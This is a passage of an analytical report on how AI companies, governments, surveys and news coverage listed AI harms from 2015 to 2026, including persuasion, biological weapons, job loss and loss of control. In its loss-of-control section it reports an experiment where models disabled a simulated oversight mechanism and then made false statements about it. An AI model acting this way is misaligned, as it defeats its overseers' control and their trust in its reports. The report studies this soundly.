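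In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticized the fifth criterion. He accepted that a company could leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but argued that the people who would have to stop harmful persuasion might be persuaded not to. This argument is convincing for a model at the critical level defined in 2023, but much less so for ordinary propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can contest. He also wanted OpenAI to make persuasion at least a research category. OpenAI had just created a list for risks that it could not yet measure well, so leaving persuasion off that list too suggests that it did not expect persuasion to cause severe harm as it defined the term.

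Reaction to the rest of the revision was more mixed. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it gave more attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes while being used inside the company. But the post still found the safeguards against such models inadequate.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

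Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, added harmful manipulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists five threats in that version: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

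Growth in AI capability cannot explain why OpenAI removed this harm from its list in April and Google DeepMind added it to its own in September. Both companies could see the same published research on persuasive chatbots, and nobody had shown that models were becoming less persuasive. The change of government in Washington is also a weak explanation. OpenAI acted three months after Trump took office, when "misinformation" was already a partisan word, but it gave no political reason, and Google DeepMind acted under the same administration.

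METR lists three threats in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025: CBRN weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations. Persuasion is not among them, so OpenAI brought its main list closer to Anthropic's when it removed persuasion.

Anthropic's largest recent revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, mostly changed what the company would do about a risk. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found 86 material changes in version 3.0. Anthropic had previously promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures it had in place. It now promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that a single company could realistically keep, and it separated these from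 its recommendations for the whole industry.

It also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but whose thresholds were still unclear. Like OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns, that list had made it possible to include new harms in the framework before anyone could define them precisely.

### How manipulation returned in 2026

OpenAI's published frameworks covered manipulation again a year after the company dropped persuasion. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices met new legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice for the EU AI Act. The framework sets risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks that companies are to assess under the EU code,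 which was completed in July 2025. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic similarly published a compliance framework in December 2025 and added what it called "nascent" risk tiers for harmful manipulation in March 2026, according to the document's change log.

| Company | Latest version of main framework, September 2026 | Persuasion or manipulation |
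|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Removed from the main framework in April 2025; in the compliance framework from May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Not among the main threats in version 2.2; risk tiers in the compliance framework from March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Added to the main framework in September 2025 |

Regulation best explains OpenAI's second change, because the company says it wrote the new document to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's thresholds for manipulation appear in that document but not in its main framework, so a reader has to check both to learn that the company dropped the subject from one and covers it in the other. Regulation may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added manipulation two months after the EU completed its code and used the same phrase as the code.

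OpenAI's main list may soon change again. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What twelve companies cover

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025. The following totals come from METR's survey of the threats in each framework, and they count automated AI research and autonomous models under loss of control.

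| Harm | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or other CBRN weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattack | 11 |
| Loss of control | 8 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Job loss, privacy, environment | 0 |

The frameworks of Google DeepMind and the chip designer Nvidia cover manipulation. Nvidia also lists unlawful discrimination on a large scale, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, lists discrimination too. Unlike the other ten companies, which wrote about catastrophes, Nvidia and Cohere also wrote about risks in particular uses of AI, so their lists are closer to the ethics codes of 2019.

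*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the companies monitored two to four areas of risk. Most gave no reason for choosing those areas or leaving others out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not show why the excluded risks didn't meet them.

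Cohere was more explicit than most companies about what it left out. It excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-copying AI, saying that research on them was immature and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen. Google DeepMind and OpenAI considered much the same evidence and kept some of these subjects, so the state of the research alone does not determine what a company lists.

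No company scored above 10% for having a way to discover new kinds of risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately used standards that older industries had taken decades to develop, and because they assessed only what companies had written down. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write its framework. Still, a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

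### "Safe" and "ethics" in OpenAI's texts

A company's everyday vocabulary, like its framework categories, is a measure of its priorities. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) covers 454 OpenAI texts published between December 2015 and July 2025, of which 424 were website articles and 30 were research publications. The researchers counted groups of related words by year, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one entry, and read the texts that mentioned ethics.

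| Mentions on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and its variants | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| "Risk" | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| "Responsible" | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| "Ethics" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The counts are not adjusted for the growing amount of text on the website, so some of the rise in "safe" may only reflect OpenAI publishing more. Comparisons within one year are more reliable because both words come from the same articles. In 2024, "safe" was about 98 times as common as "ethics". But "ethics" had been rare from the start, with two mentions in 2019 against 121 for "safe", so OpenAI had not replaced one vocabulary with the other, at least on its website.

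Even the seven mentions in 2024 overstate the company's interest. The article that used the word "ethics" most was about a new chief compliance officer, and used it only in the title of his previous job at Uber. Some form of the word appeared in 17% of the 180 research publications checked, compared with 4% of web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in "ethics washing", or using ethics to improve its reputation without accepting real limits. The word counts are weak evidence for this, because a company can work on biased hiring software and call it a safety problem, or write often about ethics and do nothing. The counts are better evidence that OpenAI used "safety" for a wide range of subjects. It still did so in 2025, while the British and American governments were removing the word from the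 names of their institutes.

For *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou closely read 75 safety documents from three AI companies. They found that the companies described risk as urgent and far-reaching, and spread responsibility for it among themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. A company can therefore publish a long list of harms while remaining vague about who will deal with them.

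### Changes that companies did not announce

OpenAI announced in its change log and on its website that it had removed persuasion. Many smaller changes to company frameworks were much harder to notice. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A commitment might be to test a model before release or to let outsiders examine it. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered such things as a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or how firmly it binds the company.

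For eight of the revisions, the company published its own account of what was new. In these revisions, 64% of material changes were not clearly announced. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% only vaguely, for instance by naming a class of commitments without saying how they had changed. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

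Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. When companies weakened a commitment, they failed to announce it clearly in 70% of cases, compared with 52% when they strengthened one.

Zhu measured commitments, not harm categories, so these percentages do not show how often companies quietly dropped a harm. A company can keep biological weapons on its list while weakening every promise about them. Google DeepMind, for example, kept automated AI research in version 3.0 but changed the threshold. The earlier version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of what would count, while version 3.0 referred only to substantial acceleration. In its announcement, the company said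 it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The coding has limits too. AI models did much of it, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models that rechecked a sample agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether the company had announced it clearly.

Some quiet edits changed which models a list applied to. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, while the replacement covered only models that exceeded them. Cyberattacks and biological weapons stayed on the list, but Meta no longer had to check for either in a model that only matched the most capable ones.

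## Which harms rose, fell or moved over the decade?

AI help with biological weapons rose the most on government lists between 2016 and 2025, from no mention to a central place in several major texts. Loss of control also rose, but less steadily. Discrimination and privacy stayed on most lists but were dropped from some of the most prominent ones. Other changes are weaker evidence of how much anyone worried. For example, governments moved autonomous weapons to separate arms talks, and job loss disappeared from texts about frontier AI but stayed in others.

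### Six texts compared

The table covers three policy documents from the US executive branch and three international declarations, so that each text can be compared with similar ones. A harm is "central" if it, or the value it violates, has its own section, principle, priority or recommendation, or if the signatories single it out as a special concern. It is "mentioned" if it appears only elsewhere in the text, and a dash means it does not appear. A plan to use AI against climate change is not counted under environmental harm, because it describes a benefit.

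| Harm | US council report, 2016 | US order 14110, 2023 | US Action Plan, 2025 | OECD principles, 2019 | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Central | – | – | – | – | – |
| Accidents | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Job loss | Central | Central | Central | Central | – | Central |
| Discrimination | Central | Central | – | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
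| Privacy and surveillance | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | – |
| Misinformation and manipulation | – | Central | Central | – | Central | Mentioned |
| Cyberattack | Central | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | – |
| CBRN | – | Central | Central | – | Central | – |
| Loss of control and extinction | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | – | Central | – |
| Concentration of power | – | Central | – | Mentioned | – | Central |
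| Environment | – | – | – | Mentioned | – | Central |
| Children and mental health | – | Mentioned | – | – | – | – |

Job loss and cyberattack were central to all three American texts. Discrimination was central to the Obama and Biden texts and absent from Trump's, apart from his officials' complaints about "ideological bias". Misinformation was central to Trump's text, the Action Plan, only because of its section on deepfakes in court.

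No harm was central to all three international texts, and the Bletchley and Paris texts had no central harm in common.

Choosing different texts could change these results considerably. If the Seoul ministers' statement replaced the Paris one, biological weapons and loss of control would seem to be still rising in 2024. If UNESCO's 2021 recommendation replaced the OECD principles, environmental harm would have been central four years before Paris. Using European laws would keep discrimination central throughout. The length of a text also matters. Order 14110 has eight central harms, twice as many as the Action Plan, partly because it is much longer.

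The severity of the harms described also depends on who is writing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects joint statements that involve both countries. In one, participants at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial talks, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The strongest term the Bletchley signatories had used was "catastrophic".

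### AI in the Global Risks Reports

The World Economic Forum surveys experts from government, business, universities and civil society every year for its Global Risks Report. Such a survey should be a better measure than six chosen texts if the question stays the same, but the Forum has changed the item that covers AI several times.

| Edition | Item that covered AI | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
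|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | New technologies in general, with AI as one example | No comparable rank | No comparable rank |
| 2022 | "Adverse tech advances" | Outside the top ten | 8th |
| 2023 | "Frontier technologies", including AI | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| 2024 | "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | The same | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | The same | 30th | 5th |

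The rise from 8th in 2022 to 5th in 2026 compares two different things, because the 2022 item also covered technologies such as synthetic biology. Nobody can tell how AI alone would have ranked that year. Since AI got its own item in 2024, its rank has hardly changed on either time horizon. The big change came when the Forum decided, after the release of ChatGPT, to ask about AI separately.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, AI ranks 30th of 33 risks over two years but 5th over ten. The Forum suggests that respondents may consider the harms fairly distant, or may see them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The two-year ranking gives some support to the second explanation, because misinformation is 2nd and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI contributes to both. A respondent who fears AI-generated propaganda can rank misinformation high and AI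 near the bottom.

The first explanation fits less well with another result in the same report. When the Forum asked respondents to pick the top risk for 2026 itself, AI came 8th, its first appearance in that top ten, though only 4% chose it. Because each respondent picked just one risk, a small group of very worried people could lift AI into the top ten. They would have much less effect when everybody rates the severity of every risk, which probably measures how worried the average respondent is.

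Technological risks as a group have become more prominent. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the 2022 edition had one technological risk in each of its two-year and ten-year top tens. The 2026 edition had two in the two-year list and three in the ten-year list. Respondents were still calmer about technology than about most other subjects. 32% expected a stable or calm two years for technological risks, while nearly two-thirds expected a turbulent or stormy time in geopolitics.

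### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Each edition has a chapter or section for every risk it treats separately.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
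|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content used against individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes, with other crime |
| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Under "dual use science" | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
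| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unequal access between countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The first two editions have nearly the same list, although the heading on biology became more specific. The third dropped six subjects and added one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that, after consultation, they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement other work, including that of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also note that the Bletchley signatories had made a similar distinction between frontier risks and broader concerns such as fairness and privacy.

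Scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes, which all have real victims, stayed on the list, so this was not a cut of present harms in favour of speculative ones. The labour market also stayed, the only one of the six broad social and economic subjects in the earlier editions to do so. Bias and privacy were at least as well documented as the risks that stayed, but the writers judged that others should cover them. For a minister who reads only this report, the effect could be much the same as a deletion, because the report no longer has a chapter on biased systems.

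Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the 2026 summit, wrote in a foreword to the report that the edition reviews impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". It has chapters on the first two but not on concentration of power.

### How common each harm is in larger collections

Discussion of AI grew so fast that a harm could take up a smaller share of it even as more people talked about that harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recalled in 2023 that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2017, according to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of transcripts. Five delegations raised it in 2022. The Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) counted 39 speeches that mentioned it in 2023. In 2026 the Assembly's president counted 128 delegations out of 194,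 more than spoke about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). These counts come from different people, who may not have used the same rules, but no plausible difference in method could explain growth this large.

For the content of policy documents, the largest collection is the one that Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used. They had a language model rate more than 950 documents by how well each covered the risks in a standard taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project with a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the five subjects that the most documents covered:

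- weaknesses in the security of AI systems
- failures of governance
- systems that are not capable or robust enough
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

The five harms that the fewest documents covered were environmental harm, the centralisation of power, the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work and culture.

The collection is mostly American documents in English, many of them federal proposals that never became law. The model also tended to overrate documents that used the language of governance, which may explain part of the high ranking of "failures of governance". Privacy's place near the top is easier to believe, because legislators have been writing about data protection for decades and can adapt existing wording.

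*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks in all 18 published reports by American state AI committees, dated 2020 to 2025, with those in the research literature. It uses a later version of the AI Risk Repository, with 65 documents, as its source for the literature.

| Harm | State committee reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
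| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 16% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The states' list closely resembles the standard list of 2019, even though most of the committees reported after the Bletchley Declaration. Migineishvili and colleagues counted any mention of a risk, however brief, and found no committee that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which the declaration had covered. The committees' job explains much of this. They advised state governments on schools, hiring, public services and policing, where a biased or faulty system is a practical problem for an agency, while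 weapons and advanced AI are matters for the federal government.

Counting entries can give misleading results. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, 72 of the 314 categories concern privacy and 60 concern discrimination, together 42% of the total. These counts are high because the paper combines every kind of discriminatory act with every protected characteristic, from race to pregnancy, and does the same with privacy violations and types of data. It doesn't do this for malware or weapons.

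The same study is more useful for comparing the risks that laws mention with those they regulate. European data protection law and the AI Act together mention risks in 23 of the study's mid-level categories. The count is 7 when limited to risks for which the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for high-risk or prohibited uses.

Government lists also added some harms later than companies did. Nearly every company policy in the study banned AI-generated sexual material involving children, yet only one of the six texts in the comparison table touches on harm to children. Harm to users' mental health appeared on official lists even later, in 2026, when the International AI Safety Report included it in a new chapter on human autonomy that discusses emotional dependence on AI companions.

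### What the news and company filings emphasised

News coverage focused most on economic and political harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find and sort the negative effects of AI in 16,312 articles, and a single article could include several effects.

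| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy loss and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as excessive reliance on AI and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles, nearly twice as many as discrimination. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment much less often (0.7% against 2.4%). In a test on 1,060 examples, the model put about 15% in a clearly wrong category, so small differences are unreliable. The study also treats almost three years as one period, so it cannot show which harms rose or fell within it.

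*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study of opinion pieces and other argumentative texts, found that writers had put more emphasis on short-term risks since the release of ChatGPT. It also found that academics led the debate more than politicians did.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In a closer reading of 50 companies' filings, the most common subjects were new laws, lawsuits and competitors. None of the 50 named environmental harm, job displacement or dangerous capabilities.

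Those omissions are weak evidence of what the companies believed, because a filing is supposed to list risks to the company and its shareholders. A firm that replaces half its staff with software may harm the staff but benefit its shareholders, so it has no reason to list this as a risk. Cyberattacks and fraud, which hurt the firm itself, appeared often.

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, and mentions of every type of risk became more common. Between 2022 and 2025, the share that mentioned cybersecurity risks from AI rose from 1.6% to 25.7%, overtaking the share that mentioned reputational or ethical risks, which rose from 2.9% to 15.9%. Reputational or ethical risks fell from the third most common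 type to the fifth.

The model often chose a different risk category than a human reader did, so the exact percentages are unreliable, though this gap is fairly wide. Most of the warnings also gave little detail. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had AI risk disclosures that Jaworski and Sutton classed as substantive, meaning that they described a specific mechanism and what the company was doing about it. Seven reports in the whole collection disclosed harm that AI had already caused.

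### Autonomous weapons went to arms talks

Autonomous weapons fell most sharply in the comparison table. They had their own recommendation in 2016, but none of the later texts mentions them. Yet governments discussed them more as the decade went on. Countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. In the summer of 2023, Guterres asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. That December, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4.

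Once diplomats had a separate place to discuss weapons, there were good reasons to leave them out of general AI texts. Many of the people who drafted these texts worked for ministries of technology or trade and had no authority over the armed forces. The OECD deals with economic policy, and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. Including weapons could also have led some countries not to sign, since those that most wanted a ban were often negotiating the same declaration as those developing the weapons.

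In their UN speeches, which were not bound by this division of labour, some leaders continued to mention autonomous weapons alongside other AI risks. Digital Watch Observatory found mentions of autonomous weapons in the 2023 debate, and its summary of one day of the 2025 debate includes calls for rules on military uses of AI.

Company lists also changed. *AIR 2024* compared OpenAI's usage policies from 2023 and 2024 and found that the category for the military and warfare had been removed. It suggested that the company's focus or legal strategy may have changed. A treaty between governments does not do the same job as a company's ban on military customers, so the subject did not move to another forum in this case.

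### Job loss faded and came back

In 2016, job loss was the AI harm that people disagreed about least. It was still a familiar subject in 2019. That year, Spain's representative told the UN that future jobs must be decent, and Slovenia's quoted an estimate that AI would do as much as 80% of future work, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 74th session* (2019). Job loss was missing from the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but was one of the priorities at the Paris AI summit in 2025.

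The decline in mentions of job loss was real but limited. Job loss stayed central to the American texts and was missing mainly from lists with another purpose, such as ethics codes for developers and the Bletchley programme, whose organisers had left mass automation to other processes. In *AIR 2024*, harm to workers was also the clearest difference between government and company policies, because no company policy covered any of the worker harms named in Executive Order 14110.

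Parliamentary debates provide the best evidence of renewed attention to AI's effects on work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then had a language model judge whether each speech connected the technology to work. The share of AI speeches that made this connection rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in 2026. Speeches about AI also became more common, so the share of all speeches that were about AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

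Many of these speakers were not worried, however. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties described AI as an opportunity for work in at least 80% of their speeches that took a clear view. About nine in ten such speeches from the radical left described it as a threat. Social democrats described it as an opportunity about as often as a threat. The radical right's optimism is surprising because earlier research had found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties.

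Speakers also rarely proposed compensating people who lose their jobs. Income support, shorter hours and similar measures made up 2.3% of the responses they suggested, while investment and help with adopting AI made up 55.2%. The subject of jobs had returned, but the debate was now about how fast to adopt AI and on what terms, and mass unemployment was only part of it. Some politicians did put mass unemployment first. In October 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade.

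### Environmental harm and concentration of power stayed marginal

The comparison table makes these two harms look more important than they were. Each is central to the Paris statement, and Biden's order has a section on competition, but both rank near the bottom of almost every larger count. They were among the least covered subjects in the 950 governance documents, and each appeared in only three of the 18 state reports. The 2026 International AI Safety Report no longer has a chapter on either.

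Environmental harm was the most neglected. Allaham and colleagues had to add a category for it to those in the *AIR 2024* taxonomy, because none of the policies behind the taxonomy had led to one. They also had to add existential risk, but that gap partly reflects the taxonomy's exclusion of frontier safety frameworks. In 2025, 2.9% of British annual reports mentioned AI's environmental impact, while 8.5% mentioned its effects on the workforce.

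One reason may be that officials saw AI mainly as a way to help the environment. State committees wrote about using AI to manage power grids, monitor forests and reduce waste on farms, but Migineishvili and colleagues found that they barely mentioned the energy needed to train large models. In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House treated electricity as something AI companies needed more of. On that view, a power shortage is a problem for AI, but the emissions from powering AI don't count as a harm.

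Concentration of power is hard to define and measure. It can mean a few companies controlling the market for chips, a government using AI to control its citizens, or rich countries leaving poor ones behind. Competition authorities already deal with the first of these, so an AI framework could leave it out. Companies also have little reason to include their own dominance in a list of risks.

Concern about the concentration of AI in a few firms was stronger outside AI policy documents. In the 2026 Global Risks Report, "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", which covers more than AI, rose two places to 11th in the ranking of risks over the next ten years, and respondents from governments ranked it 10th. Digital Watch Observatory reported that delegates at the UN in 2025 raised the influence of global technology corporations and asked for fairer access to AI for developing countries.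 Many of those countries have no company that builds frontier models, so the concentration of AI in a few foreign firms is already a problem for them.

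## Did the lists follow what AI systems could do?

The lists usually did not follow what AI systems could do. Of the six harms in the table below, only synthetic media, such as fake video, clearly reached a prominent list just after AI systems could produce it. Writers named most of the others years before any system could cause them. What people did about a harm once it was on a list followed capability more closely. In 2025 and 2026, companies added safeguards and held back models soon after worrying test results.

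### Six harms by date

The test compares the date each harm appeared on a prominent list with the date an AI system first showed the relevant ability. If the harm was listed a year or two after the ability appeared, the list's writers may have been reacting to what systems could do. If it was listed first, they must have relied on a forecast, a theory or somebody's warning. If systems keep getting better at causing a harm while its entry stays the same or disappears, the list is not following what systems can do.

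The evidence on what AI systems could do comes mainly from the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), and the British government tests in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some harms may have been mentioned earlier than the lists suggest, so the list dates are the latest possible dates of first mention.

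| Harm | On a prominent list by | Ability shown | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | February 2018, Brundage and colleagues | Late 2017: face-swapped videos | Ability, by months |
| Job loss | January 2015, Russell and colleagues | 2025–2026: a fast-rising share of real freelance projects | List, for professional work |
| Biological weapons | March 2023, British white paper | 2025: better weapons plans than with the internet alone, in trials by Anthropic | List, by about two years |
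| Cyberattack | October 2016, White House council | 2016 for specialised systems; 2025 for general-purpose models on expert tasks, according to the AI Security Institute | Depends on the kind of system |
| Loss of control | January 2015, Russell and colleagues | Parts of it in 2024 experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe | List, by nine years or more |
| Persuasion | February 2018, Brundage and colleagues | 2020 model; experiment published in 2024 | List, by two to six years |

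In December 2017, the news site Motherboard reported on a Reddit user who was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Two months later, Brundage and colleagues listed fake videos as a political threat. More than three years after that, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that required people to label deepfakes. For synthetic media, growing AI capability therefore explains the timing of the expert list better than that of the proposed law.

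Job loss is harder to date because machines have been replacing workers for centuries. Writers in 2015 and 2016 were worried about something broader, which AI systems have only recently come close to. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Parliamentary speeches about AI and work increased over roughly the same period, which fits the capability explanation. But job loss had already been on the lists for years, and the Bletchley Declaration left it out at a time when models were improving quickly.

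Lists included loss of control further ahead of the evidence than any other harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would require AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In a 2024 experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems were not yet capable enough to cause a full loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. By April that reason was weaker, because a model had completed a simulated cyberattack that would take a person about 20 hours.

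### Biological weapons: from forecast to measurement

When British officials mentioned biosecurity in March 2023, there was no good evidence that a chatbot would help an attacker more than a search engine would. An experiment later that year compared attack plans written with and without a language model and, according to Anthropic, found no statistically significant difference.

In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory study in which some participants had a version of Claude and others had only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but the study had only eight participants and used basic procedures, so it could have missed a real effect. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. Many experts had assumed that novices would fail because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, but the results suggested that this barrier might be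 lower than they thought.

The results changed in 2025. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Models had also become better at answering practical questions. In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at finding faults in virology procedures.

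Even with a good plan, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and persistence to make a weapon, and a written exercise tests none of these. AI companies helped to fund a larger laboratory study of how much models help novices with the practical work, but its results were not yet available when Bengio and colleagues published.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted without waiting for that study. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. It used separate AI classifiers to check questions and answers in real time and block help with CBRN weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop long, detailed assistance, and Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as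 the chemical formula for sarin. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's very large files.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. Google DeepMind also added protections that year, after one of its models set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

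Three competitors took the same step within months of each other, which is strong evidence that capability influenced the timing. But all three had written biological thresholds into their safety frameworks earlier, when the evidence was much weaker. The models' test results explain why the safeguards came in 2025, but not why the companies were testing for biological weapons.

Order 14110 was also early in setting a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Researchers have since used such a model to design a significantly modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Listing the danger had not led most developers of biological AI tools to do much about it. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

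### Cyberattack: an old entry and a sudden jump

AI's ability to attack computers was growing before general-purpose models existed. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which automated systems found and exploited flaws in one another's software. The White House council published its list that October. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues warned about automated hacking over about the next five years.

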